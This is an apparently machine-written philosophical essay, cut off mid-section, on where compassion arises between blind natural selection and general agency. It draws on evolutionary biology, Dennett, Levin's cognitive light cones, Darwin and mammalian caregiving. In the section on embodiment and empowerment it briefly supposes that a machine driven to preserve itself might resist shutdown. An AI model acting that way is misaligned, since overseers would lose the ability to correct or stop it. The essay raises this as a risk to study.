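# Where Compassion Begins Between Blind Optimisation and General Agency

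## What the question asks

Compassion is concern at another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it for the other's sake. Most people feel it at times, and some researchers credit other mammals with it too. Natural selection, which produced people and other mammals, has no compassion. Inherited variants spread when they leave more copies than others, regardless of whether creatures suffer as a result. General agency is at the opposite extreme. It is the capacity to pursue a wide range of goals in unfamiliar situations by reasoning about consequences. A general agent might or might not be compassionate. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. If that is right, an agent's skill at reasoning does not determine what it cares about.

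Compassion arose at least once between blind optimisation and general agency. It is less clear that it arose at a definite point, or that every agent must pass that point to develop general reasoning. This is most doubtful for designed agents, whose makers choose their objective or training, whether or not they specify the agents' values directly. How much of the account of compassion in animals applies to such agents depends partly on how closely training resembles evolution.

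### A process and its products

Blind optimisation is a process that accumulates what works without representing a goal or looking ahead. Natural selection is the standard case. Mutations arise at random, those that help their carriers reproduce become more common, and after enough rounds the result can look engineered. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, give the estimate that eyes evolved independently more than forty times from eyeless ancestors. As they explain, an engineer can plan and start from scratch, whereas selection can only modify what already exists, and each intermediate form has to work well enough to survive. A lineage can therefore miss a solution obvious to any engineer because the right mutation never occurred, and it can also reach solutions that no engineer would have thought of.

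Selection tends to build animals that reproduce well, but Tooby and Cosmides deny that animals are trying to reproduce well. They call organisms adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers, because organisms carry out the routines that worked for their ancestors. If a woman salts her eggs, someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers will ask how the salt helps her to have children. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives her a taste for salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* gives a similar example. If taste buds tracked fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. This does not happen, because taste buds still respond as they did when calories were scarce.

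Tooby and Cosmides expect animals to have local goals such as "protect your infant", and they doubt that any computational system could hold "maximize your fitness" as a goal at all. Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a trait, which is how its effects on reproduction made it spread, from the proximate explanation, which is the mechanism in the animal that produces the behaviour now. The ultimate explanation of a mother's care may be entirely that it helped copy her genes, while the proximate explanation is that she wants her child to stop hurting.

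The familiar argument that kindness must be selfish underneath because genes are "selfish" confuses a metaphor about replication with a fact about motive. McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, describe selection as a mindless process that builds "benefit-delivery devices", systems that evolved at least partly because of the benefits they bring to others. They add that knowing why such a device evolved reveals little about how it works. For example, a device that evolved because favours were returned might do no more than prompt help when a stranger's accent matches one's own, since a shared accent would have made another meeting likely. An animal with that device would benefit from reciprocity without expecting a return.

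A final preference is a preference for something for its own sake, and an instrumental preference is for something because it leads to something else one wants. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good as an end and not as a means to one's own. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. Psychological egoists claim that her ultimate goal was some benefit to herself, whether or not she knew it. Evolutionary theory does not prove them right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out, any genetically based trait, including a disposition to psychological altruism, can evolve if it has the right feedback effect on the genes that influence it. This shows only that real concern for others could have evolved, and whether it did is a question about mechanisms.

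### Helping without a motive

Selection can also favour helping where no motive exists. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry group members, vervet monkeys whose alarm calls draw a predator's attention to the caller, and sterile worker insects that tend a queen's brood all their lives. An animal that kept its meal or stayed silent should leave more offspring than one that helped, so the survival of these habits needs explaining.

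The biologist William Hamilton gave the main explanation in 1964. A gene for helping can spread when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring. Their relatedness, r, is the probability that the two share a gene because both inherited it from a common ancestor. For full siblings, r is 0.5. Suppose an act leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives a sibling three more. Then rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the c of 1, so the gene can spread. For a full cousin, r is 0.125, so the same act gives an rb of only 0.375 and selection works against it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

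No term in the inequality refers to a mind, and the helper does not need to recognise its relatives. A bird that feeds whatever sits in its nest will mostly feed its own young, and that is enough, although cuckoos exploit the habit.

Kinship matters only because it makes helpers likely to benefit other carriers of the helping gene. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows this with a simple game. Two altruists who meet get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If pairs form at random and a fraction p of the population is altruistic, the selfish average 5 + 15p and the altruists 11p, so the selfish are ahead by 5 + 4p however common altruists become. If like always meets like, the same payoffs give altruists 11 and the selfish 5. An insect that feels nothing and a person who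 feels a great deal could both meet the condition that their help goes mostly to other helpers, so evidence that helping evolved is not yet evidence of compassion.

### Dennett's ladder

If selection can produce such different kinds of helpers, it is useful to order them. The best-known ordering is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test. On each floor, something produces candidates and something else weeds them out. The floors differ in the kind of candidate and in when the weeding happens. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett calls the scheme "outrageously oversimplified" and does not present its floors as tidy historical periods.

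**Darwinian creatures** have their behaviour fixed at birth. Selection has no foresight and works on whole organisms, over generations, after they have reproduced or failed to.

**Skinnerian creatures**, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. Selection now works on individual actions within a lifetime, but only after the animal has performed them. The animal still has no foresight, so an early mistake can be fatal. Darwinian selection shaped what these creatures find rewarding, since animals with their reinforcers wired the wrong way round died out. If a companion's relief happened to work as a reward, the animal would learn to bring relief about without any grasp of what help is.

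**Popperian creatures** test candidate actions in an inner environment before trying any in the world. They are named after Karl Popper, who remarked that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Foresight becomes possible at this level, in the sense that a creature can choose an action by representing its consequences before any of them has happened.

**Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, take tools for thinking from their culture, above all words. These tools improve both the actions they consider and the way they test them. Gregorian creatures still select an action before carrying it out, but they can foresee dangers that only other people have met.

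How many animals count as Popperian depends on how strictly the term is defined. Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, because they use information about their surroundings to sort their options before acting. One of his examples is a crawling infant who will not move onto a sheet of glass over a drop, despite never having fallen. The infant's fear is useful, but it need not involve any representation of falling. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that if any filter on behaviour will do, then classical conditioning, by which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at the sound of a bell, is enough. He argues that a true Popperian creature needs something inside it that assesses consequences. People have this, and he thinks some mammals and birds might, though he leaves the matter open. His stricter definition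 is better for questions about foresight, because under Dennett's a fish could count as Popperian without representing any future event.

The ladder also doesn't measure what behaviour is for. It ranks creatures by how they arrive at actions, and a creature on any rung may help or harm others. For example, sterile ants are on the lowest rung and devote their lives to others, while human torturers are on the highest.

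### Caring, contagion and compassion

Helping behaviour is any behaviour that benefits another, whatever the motive. Emotional contagion is taking on another's emotional state, with or without concern for the other, as when one baby's crying makes other babies cry. Contagion can lead to help, but an animal that has merely caught another's distress can also end its own distress by walking away. Compassion requires the animal to want to relieve the other's suffering, rather than only its own distress. Impartial concern extends that motive to strangers on the same terms as to family and friends.

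The psychologists Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, in *Compassion* (2010), define compassion as the feeling that arises in witnessing another's suffering and that motivates a desire to help. They distinguish it from empathy, the vicarious experience of another's emotions, and from pity, which involves regarding the sufferer as inferior. To distinguish it from love, they cite Darwin's observation that a mother may passionately love her sleeping infant but can hardly feel sympathy for it at that moment. Their wording leaves open whether the desire to help is final or instrumental. The definition used here includes the phrase "for the other's sake", which makes the desire final.

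Goetz and colleagues compare this account with two rivals. If compassion were only vicarious distress, it should share the expressions and bodily responses of distress. If it were a blend of sadness and love, it should share theirs. The researchers conclude that it matches neither, since it comes with soothing touch and a bodily response that prepares a person to approach. Self-reports mostly support this conclusion, since ratings of feeling "compassionate" and "sympathetic" go together, while "sad" and "heavyhearted" form a separate cluster. The evidence from ordinary language is less clear, because people sorting emotion words put "compassion" mostly with love but often put "pity" and "sympathy" with sadness.

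Goetz and colleagues give three arguments for how compassion could have evolved. Human infants need an exceptional amount of care, so parents who responded to an infant's distress would have raised more children. People may also have preferred compassionate mates, although they concede that nobody has tested the assumption that such mates are more faithful. And compassion may have helped unrelated people form and keep cooperative relationships. These are all ultimate explanations, which give reasons why selection would have favoured care. They would hold equally well if something simpler than compassion had produced that care.

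In *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, an interview in Scientific American, the British clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert instead argues that compassion appears when a creature uses insight, foresight and self-awareness in caring and knowingly chooses to help. He describes caring itself as an algorithm of the form "if A, do B", such as nurturing an infant if it shows distress. A lion cannot decide to go circuit training, because it cannot anticipate what the exercise would do for it tomorrow. Rats and monkeys care for their young, but as far as Gilbert knows they cannot choose to do so knowing how their care will affect the young animal's development. *Compassion as a Skill* (2023), a longer statement of the approach, adds that people may care for a garden or a car, whereas compassion needs a sentient object.

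Gilbert's formal definition, a sensitivity to suffering with a commitment to try to alleviate and prevent it, stays close to the simple algorithm, as he notes. The condition of knowing choice is nearly all that separates humans from other animals in his account. That condition is demanding, since a man who snatches a toddler out of the road has chosen very little, yet most people would still credit him with compassion if he acted for the child. Gilbert does not require emotion, however. He allows that someone can act compassionately from moral reasoning alone, which Goetz and colleagues' definition would exclude. A general reasoner without emotions could therefore meet Gilbert's standard for the motive but not theirs.

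Neither account makes compassion impartial. Gilbert notes that people feel compassion more easily for kin, friends and those who share their values, and that extending it to people they dislike takes deliberate effort. *Compassion as a Skill* presents rescue as a partial exception, since people in disasters and even wars will dig out and treat the injured without asking who they are.

Whether a rescue counts as compassion depends on how compassion is defined. Suppose an ant digs out a nestmate trapped under sand because a chemical from the nestmate triggers digging. A rat opens the door of a tube that holds its cagemate. A person lifts a fallen shelf off a colleague because they understand that he is in pain and want it to stop.

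| Standard | Ant | Rat | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional contagion | No reason to suppose it | Possibly | Probably |
| A motive to relieve suffering for the other's sake | No | Disputed | Yes |
| A knowing choice to care | No | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes |
| Impartial concern for strangers | No | The act alone cannot show it | Only if a stranger would have received the same help |

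Compassion is as old as the social insects by the loosest standard, but rare even among people by the strictest. Rats are the hard case because a rat that helps a companion may be acting for the companion's sake, for company, or to stop a noise that upsets it, and experimenters have had to devise ways to tell these motives apart.

### Why there may be no single scale

Blind optimisation and general agency differ along at least three dimensions, although the word "between" suggests a single scale from evolution up to a general reasoner. Goal-directedness is the capacity to keep reaching an outcome by different means when conditions change. Foresight is the capacity to represent consequences in advance. Generality is the range of goals and situations that an agent can handle.

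Goal-directedness, foresight and versatility can occur separately, even in ordinary cases. Dennett describes a toy vehicle, invented by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, with two light sensors cross-wired to two motors. The motor whose sensor receives more light runs faster, so the vehicle turns toward a lamp wherever it starts. It has a little goal-directedness and no foresight. A chess program looks many moves ahead but can only play chess. Skinner's pigeons learned a remarkable variety of tricks, and trial and error could explain this without foresight.

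Comparative psychology gives similar results. Godfrey-Smith finds that the lower floors of Dennett's tower probably nest: animals that learn by reward also seem capable of classical conditioning, but the reverse is often not true. Above that level, abilities form a network instead of a single sequence. Bees can map their surroundings, handle abstract relations such as "larger than" and show a form of imitation, but they probably lack a rich notion of cause. In one experiment he discusses, two-year-old children who had seen an effect worked out a new action to produce it, but New Caledonian crows did not. Godfrey-Smith grants that a single innovation might underlie several of these abilities. Until someone finds one, "more advanced" has no single meaning for animals, and compassion might increase along one dimension while it decreases along another.

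Even a single dimension may have no sharp threshold. Dennett suspects that sentience comes in every grade, and he thinks we are extremely unlikely to discover a morally significant threshold. His argument does not necessarily apply to compassion. The capacity to suffer could vary gradually even if a motive directed at someone else's suffering had a fairly definite beginning, just as eyesight improves by degrees but a species either has a fear of snakes or lacks one.

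Evolution is hard to place on any of these dimensions. It has no foresight, yet it has solved a wider range of problems than any engineer, and it has reached some solutions, such as the eye, repeatedly and by different routes. Judged by its output, it would count as highly general, but it never acts in a situation or chooses between options there. LessWrong calls it "just a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce". Dennett's ground floor, correctly read, holds Darwinian creatures, which are products of selection, rather than selection itself. The lowest point on a scale of agents would then be something like an organism with fixed reflexes, and evolution, as the process that produces agents, would not be on the scale.

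This objection divides the question in two but does not dispose of it. The first part is under what conditions a process that cares about nothing builds an agent that cares about others. The second is whether compassion becomes more or less likely as an agent's goal-directedness, foresight and generality increase. The five main views differ on both.

- Care grows by degrees with goal-directedness, so that very simple systems already have a rudimentary form of it and no sharp line divides them from people.
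- Compassion begins with social and parental animals, in which selection tied feelings and motives to the distress of offspring and companions.
- Compassion is a shortcut for minds with limited foresight, which help because they feel moved to and could not work out case by case when helping pays.
- General reason leads to compassion, because an agent that reasons well enough will recognise that another's suffering matters as its own does.
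- History and construction decide the matter, and two agents with the same level of agency can differ completely in whether they care.

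## The view that care grows by degrees with goal-directedness

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, care may too. The biologist Michael Levin and several colleagues hold this view and apply it even to single cells. On their account, a bacterium already cares about something, and a dog cares about more. Compassion develops when the process that keeps a creature alive extends to other creatures.

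The account depends on a very minimal notion of a goal. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) uses the word as control engineers do, to mean a particular state that a feedback system works to bring about. A thermostat would have a goal in this sense, and so would the cells of a tadpole's head. When experimenters disturbed tadpoles so that the organs of the face lay in abnormal positions, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual routes and stopped only when they had formed a largely normal frog's face. In the kidney, about ten cells normally form the ring of a tubule, but when experimenters greatly enlarged the cells, single cells bent around themselves to make tubules of the same diameter. In each case, the cells reach the same outcome by different means, which is what goal-directedness requires, and they do so without a brain. Levin makes almost no claims about consciousness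 and leaves open whether it feels like anything to be one of these cells.

### Stress, care and the cognitive light cone

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, builds on this with three linked definitions. Stress is the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is how capable an agent is of identifying and seeking that relief. A bacterium in water with too little sugar is under stress. Its effort to reach more sugar is care, and its intelligence is its skill at getting there when conditions change. The paper also uses "stress" to translate the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, usually translated as "suffering", so in its vocabulary any agent short of its optimum is in a sense suffering.

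On this view, agents can be compared by their cognitive light cones, a concept Levin introduced in 2019. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything it could influence and everything that could have influenced it. An agent's cognitive light cone is the span in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar concentration immediately around it, with little memory or predictive power. A dog remembers much more and can predict the near future, but it probably cannot care about an event a hundred miles away in two months. Human goals can cover the whole planet and extend past a person's own death, and people can even commit to goals that look unachievable.

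Doctor and colleagues draw a separate cone for the states that an agent can physically reach, which need not match the cone of what it cares about. A chess player who has lost the queen and both rooks may still hope for a checkmate that needs them. People can also affect things they don't care about, as when someone walks across a lawn and crushes ants without noticing.

The cone does not depend on what an agent is made of, so Doctor and colleagues can place a tick, a person and a robot on the same chart. They think it futile to ask whether something is cognitive, since every capacity of mind evolved gradually, and would instead ask what kind of mind it has and how much. The chart shows how far an agent's goals extend but not how many different things the agent can do, so a narrow planner and a versatile one might have cones of the same size.

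### How care turns outward

The mechanism for compassion begins with a homeostatic loop, such as the one that keeps a body's temperature or blood sugar steady. A sensor reads the agent's own condition, and the agent acts until the reading matches a set point. These loops are modular, so the sensor can change while the rest stays the same. If the sensor also begins to take in information about another agent's condition, the other agent's stress registers as a deviation from the set point, and the first agent spends energy to correct it.

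Doctor and colleagues claim that this step also increases intelligence. An agent whose goals include another's condition has more to monitor and predict, so its cone is larger. A more intelligent agent is better at noticing other agents and their stress, which gives it more to care about. They expect this loop to operate over evolution and within a single life.

The most detailed biological example given for this view is the gap junction, a channel that joins the interiors of neighbouring cells. When an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium can pass straight into the next. The calcium carries no mark of its origin, so the second cell cannot distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own. Cells joined in this way cooperate because each injury soon affects them all. On this view, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self now includes the whole connected group. A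 single cell strives to become two cells, whereas a connected group can build a hand with the right number of fingers. If the connections fail, cells may go back to dividing for themselves and treat the rest of the body as surroundings, which results in cancer.

Gap junctions are good evidence that small goal-seekers can combine into a larger one, but they are a poor model of compassion because a cell does not register another cell's injury as belonging to another. The closest parallel among animals is emotional contagion, in which an animal that catches another's distress can relieve its own by leaving. Doctor and colleagues answer this problem with the Buddhist view that the self is a model an agent constructs, using the same machinery it uses to model others. If no enduring self benefits even when an agent relieves its own stress, the agent has no special reason to relieve only its own.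 This argument is about why one should care for others, and it doesn't show that any particular animal does.

The Bodhisattva vow is at the far end of their scale. It is a Mahayana Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings throughout space and time. Anyone who sincerely takes the vow acquires a goal without limits, and Doctor and colleagues conclude that the person's care, and with it their intelligence, has become open-ended. They also grant that the person is unlikely to notice any such change and will mostly carry on as before. This makes it doubtful that wider care *necessarily* brings more intelligence. A parent whose child falls ill has a harder problem than before and may learn a great deal in trying to solve it, but caring about the child is not enough to make the parent able to cure the illness.

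### Where value begins

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also starts with self-maintenance in simple organisms, but reaches a less generous conclusion about what they care for. He defines values as systematic preferences. A ball goes wherever someone pushes it, and a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Living things differ because they are autopoietic, meaning they continually produce their own components, and they die if this process stops. Because it can easily stop, some conditions are good for an organism and others bad, a distinction Heylighen takes to be the origin of value.

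Organisms act on the distinction through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a harmful option before natural selection can eliminate the organisms that choose it. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste substitutes for selection, so the animal doesn't have to die of poison for its lineage to avoid the fruit.

Campbell thought of the selectors as a nested hierarchy, in which later ones tend to be more abstract and to work over longer periods. Heylighen begins it with the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out. The next level is chemotaxis, in which a bacterium changes direction whenever its situation is getting worse. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal that can picture what would happen in a thorn bush avoids it before getting hurt, much as Dennett's Popperian creatures do. At the top,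 people imagine several futures and consciously adopt one as a goal. The organism doesn't add everything up into a single score at any level. For example, when a hungry animal approaching food hears a twig crack, fear may override its hunger.

This is an account of where value comes from, and compassion appears late in it, if at all. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness. At the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, and sees others primarily as rivals. He grants that people sometimes put others first, and his list of selectors includes brain systems that modulate attachment. But neither the membrane nor chemotaxis involves care for other creatures. If he is right, a bacterium has the beginnings of value but not of compassion, and we need a further explanation of why some of its descendants came to care about one another.

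The two accounts also disagree about machines. Doctor and colleagues compare stress to the loss function of a learning system, a number that training drives down, and *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) applies the same model of stress, care and intelligence equally to biological, technological and hybrid systems. Heylighen denies that current AI has inherent values. A language model does not produce its own components, and if its power failed, it would do nothing to restore it. Its goals come from users, and its makers select it for usefulness, so in his terms it has only "acquired preferences". He still thinks that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from their training texts, so he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them. He also warns that selection could give AI agents values of their own if they began to copy themselves with variation.

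The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that autopoiesis cleanly separates machines from organisms. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, he imagines a solar-powered robot that keeps itself running by moving toward light when its charge is low. Recharging alone does not meet Heylighen's standard, which requires a system to produce its own parts, but Heylighen does not claim that only biological organisms could ever meet it.

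Even if all of current AI's preferences are acquired, that would not settle whether it could be compassionate. "Acquired" describes where a preference came from, and an acquired preference can also be final. Someone who learns to love music at fifty may love it for its own sake.

### From vulnerability to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how self-maintenance could lead to concern for others. They describe an agent whose sensors, limbs and decision-making are all part of the world and can be damaged by it. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent can do nothing further once it enters them. To avoid these states for as long as possible, the agent should keep its options open.

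Empowerment measures how open an agent's options are. It is roughly the amount of influence the agent's actions have over its future states. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a terminal state such as death, every action leads to the same state, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid death without being told to.

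Christov-Moore and colleagues see two ways for such an agent to come to care for others. The first is that companions widen its options. Suppose an agent can reach eight states alone (3 bits) and thirty-two with a partner's help (5 bits). If the partner is injured, the agent gains 2 bits by restoring it to health. The second is that the agent's self-model may expand. An agent that cannot perfectly control even its own body has no firm line between itself and the world, so it may come to include in its self-model whatever reliably coordinates with it. They suggest that social animals bond quickly with others that mimic or synchronise with them for a similar reason.

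The calculation about partners gives a reason to help only as long as the partner is useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues call such help "instrumentally valuable". If the agent could reach sixty-four states by taking its partner's food, the same calculation would favour theft, by 6 bits to 5. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that restricting others is frequently a mistake in an open-ended world where some losses are permanent, because it leaves everyone more vulnerable. That may well be true among agents who depend on one another, but the paper leaves comparing competitive and cooperative settings to future work.

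Self-expansion comes closer to compassion, since an agent might protect a part of its extended self without calculating. But the extended self includes only those who coordinate reliably with the agent, and a dying stranger coordinates with nobody and has no options to offer in return. Most people would consider helping that stranger a central case of compassion. Christov-Moore and colleagues also admit that a machine driven to preserve itself might resist being shut down, although they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

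### Large goals and cruel ones

Much of the claim that care grows with goal-directedness is true by definition. If stress is any gap between an agent's actual and optimal states, and care is concern to close that gap, then every goal-directed agent cares. Its care also grows with its goals, because the light cone measures both. Nothing a bacterium did could count as evidence against this. Doctor and colleagues say they mean compassion "in the sense of practical concern", a willingness and ability to spend energy on monitoring and controlling something. Levin argues that biologists should judge such ways of speaking by whether they lead to better experiments. Talk of goals may pass that test in research on regeneration and cancer, but this would not show whether a cell is concerned for anyone else.

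The claim that inward-facing sensors can turn outward is substantive, but it doesn't explain why an agent that senses another's distress would try to relieve it. A wolf that picks out a limping elk senses the elk's stress, but is only looking for a meal. A torturer may follow a prisoner's pain as closely as a nurse follows a patient's, but the nurse is trying to reduce the pain and the torturer to keep it up. They differ in their set points, and better sensors would not change that. In experiments that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, artificial agents that could observe a partner's need did not help until that need became part of their own drive.

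Doctor and colleagues would not say that the torturer cares for his victim, since they define care as concern for *relief* and speak of making others' stress a primary goal. But their account must then explain why an agent would acquire that goal, and modular sensors alone do not explain it. The goal also does not seem to be just more of what the bacterium has. Concern for others can vary in strength and in how many it covers, but some agents have none, however large their other goals.

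"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" considers agents with vast and unkind goals, such as a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone in space and time for his own pleasure. The paper argues that personal wants are limited and predictable, whereas a Bodhisattva has to learn the different needs of countless beings. It concludes that the Bodhisattva's cone is truly infinite and the tyrant's only appears to be. Yet a tyrant with simple wants may need to know a great deal about his subjects to control them all.

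Māra, whom they call "the Buddhist devil", is a harder case because he wants nothing for himself. He wants to prevent every being's awakening, so his concern with others reaches as far as the Bodhisattva's. They answer tentatively that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measurement and change than endless transformation. This fits badly with their own account of intelligence as reaching a goal despite disturbance. A homeostatic loop also keeps things as they are, and doing so can be very demanding when billions of beings are trying to change them.

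If these replies succeed, they show that the most caring agent would have the largest goals, but not that agents with large goals tend to care. Doctor and colleagues consider this converse only for an agent that vows to know everything. They suggest that passivity might hold back such an agent, since knowledge for its own sake includes no drive to change anything, and they speculate that superintelligence may require care. Their example of a person who has not taken the Bodhisattva vow gives the converse less support, because this person may have explored distant galaxies with a view to space travel many generations from now and still lack the Bodhisattva's concern for all beings. They also recommend that people create only beings with a large capacity for outward-facing compassion, which would be unnecessary advice if large goals brought compassion with them.

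In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues adopt the 2022 paper's idea under the name "Boundless Care", but they come close to conceding the point. They warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone understands that the boundary between self and other is a construction and still fails to act with compassion. They say such insight may remove some harmful drives but may not be enough to produce benevolent ones, so they add care as a separate principle. They propose, among other things, an AI system that models other agents and gives heavy weight to signals of their distress, so that it cannot reach its own equilibrium while they are far from theirs. Such a system's concern for others would come from whoever chose the weights, and a larger light cone would only extend its reach.

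## The view that compassion begins with social and parental animals

If having large goals doesn't make an agent care about others, that concern must have another source. Many biologists and psychologists trace it to social life, and ultimately to the raising of young. When young will die without their mother, selection could favour feelings that make her respond to their distress. A turtle that buries her eggs and swims away would gain nothing by responding to a hatchling's distress.

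### Darwin's two conditions

Darwin gave the classic statement of this view in *The Descent of Man* in the 1870s. He thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours.

The social instincts lead an animal to enjoy being with its companions, feel some sympathy for them and help them. Intellect lets it remember what it has done. Hunger and anger are strong while they last, but they pass and are hard to recall vividly, whereas a social animal's attachment to its companions is always present. An animal that remembers a theft therefore compares a hunger that has faded with an attachment it still feels, and regrets what it did. Once animals can also speak, they can tell one another how to behave, and habit makes it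 easier to comply.

Darwin uses swallows to illustrate the role of memory. In autumn they often desert their late nestlings because the urge to migrate has become stronger than the urge to feed them. As far as anyone knows, swallows don't later picture their chicks dying in the cold. Darwin writes that if a swallow had a mind as active as ours, she would picture this and feel agonies of remorse once she had finished her journey and the urge to migrate had passed.

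For Darwin, morality requires both social feeling and the intellect to judge one's own actions. A Newfoundland dog that drags a child out of the water has the social feeling, but Darwin does not call its conduct moral, because he has no reason to think that it can compare its past and future actions and approve of some of them. Only fear of punishment and long-term self-interest restrain a man who has a normal intellect but no sympathy, and Darwin calls such a man "essentially a bad man".

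Darwin places compassion much earlier than the moral sense, or conscience, which he thinks requires human-level intellect. He counts sympathy among the social instincts, so dogs may already have it. In his account, the important boundary for compassion is the point at which animals became social.

Darwin also denies that every animal with social instincts and sufficient intellect would arrive at our morality. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, given how many human societies had practised infanticide. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of such a theory would mean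 the end of human virtue, and according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, The Times condemned it for undermining the social order. But Darwin's claim is about what such bees would feel obliged to do, and it does not make the killing right. His bees have social instincts, intellect and a conscience, and still show no compassion to their brothers.

Darwin also considered whether sympathy is really selfish. Adam Smith and the psychologist Alexander Bain had argued that the sight of another's hunger or cold revives our memories of it, and that we relieve the sufferer to end our own discomfort. Darwin objected that we feel far more sympathy for people we love than for people we are indifferent to, although the sight of suffering should revive the same memories in both cases. The objection is good but not decisive, since a loved one's pain may be more unpleasant to watch.

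### From offspring to companions

Darwin guessed that pleasure in company grew out of the affection between parents and young, but admitted that he didn't know how that affection had evolved. Later researchers have tried to explain it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that some brain systems at first produced pain and alarm only at threats to an animal's own body, and later responded to threats to its young as well. In her account, selection then extended these systems to mates, kin and companions. This supplies the motive that Levin's account lacks, since mothers with no drive to end their infants' distress lost their infants.

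Mammals are the obvious place to look for such a change, because every mammal mother feeds her young milk and many newborns cannot find food or keep warm alone. Churchland (2019), in *Why Mammalian Brains are Geared Toward Kindness*, cites self-sacrifice for kin or companions in wolves, marmosets, dolphins and rodents. She also includes birds, most of which tend dependent young, and says that reptiles show no hint of the impulse.

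Much of the proposed mechanism depends on oxytocin, a hormone that drives contractions in labour and the release of milk and also acts within the brain. In rats and sheep, it helps turn a female that would ignore or avoid newborns into one that cares for them. Churchland and others suggest that it later came to support bonds between adults, as in prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. Birds, fish and even some worms have closely related hormones, so the molecule alone cannot explain what is special about mammals. Prairie voles also still form pair bonds when geneticists disable their oxytocin receptor, so oxytocin is probably one part of a system for attachment. Some studies also link the hormone to nursing mothers' attacks on intruders, so attachment to one animal can go with hostility to another.

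The psychologist Stephanie Preston argues that human rescues follow the same pattern as a mother rat fetching back a pup that has rolled out of the nest. People respond most readily to a victim who is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need of something they know how to give. This pattern fits a bystander who jumps in after a drowning child better than it fits someone reading a table of malnutrition rates, although the need in the second case may be far greater.

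Another argument for putting parental care first is that help is harder to deliver than harm. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, point out that there are far more ways to damage an organism than to improve its functioning. Before two animals can trade favours, each must be able to sort its actions by how they affect the other. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that such trade is uncommon more because this ability is rare than because of what the helper gives up. Selection for helping kin would have favoured the same ability, making it easier for help to non-relatives to evolve. The ability also makes extortion and revenge possible, because an animal that knows what another values can threaten those things.

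The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy offers an explanation of how care spread beyond the mother in human evolution. According to the summary in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017), mothers in the other living apes do almost all the childcare and keep their infants in nearly constant contact. Among humans, fathers, grandparents and others do about half of it after early infancy. Marmosets, tamarins and many birds also breed cooperatively in this way. Helpers need some motive to feed or carry young that are not their own. In many species they are relatives of the young, and in some the group punishes those who don't help. Human helpers are often unrelated, and punishment seems to matter little, so Hrdy expects humans to have evolved especially strong motives to help. Infants changed too, since a child left with various adults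 does better if it can read their moods and win their attention.

The line around mammals and birds is less sharp than Churchland suggests. Crocodile mothers guard their nests and come when hatchlings call. *Zhuangzi and collaboration in animals* cites observations of snakes that seek company and associate with particular individuals, though liking company is very different from minding another's pain. Darwin credited starfish, spiders and earwigs with parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it". The qualification matters because an earwig might guard her eggs by a fixed rule, without feeling anything about them. Since parental care has evolved in many lineages, it cannot by itself mark the beginning of compassion. The account also depends on mammals and birds caring through feelings that can attach to new individuals and guide more than one kind of help.

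### Layers of empathy and steps of agency

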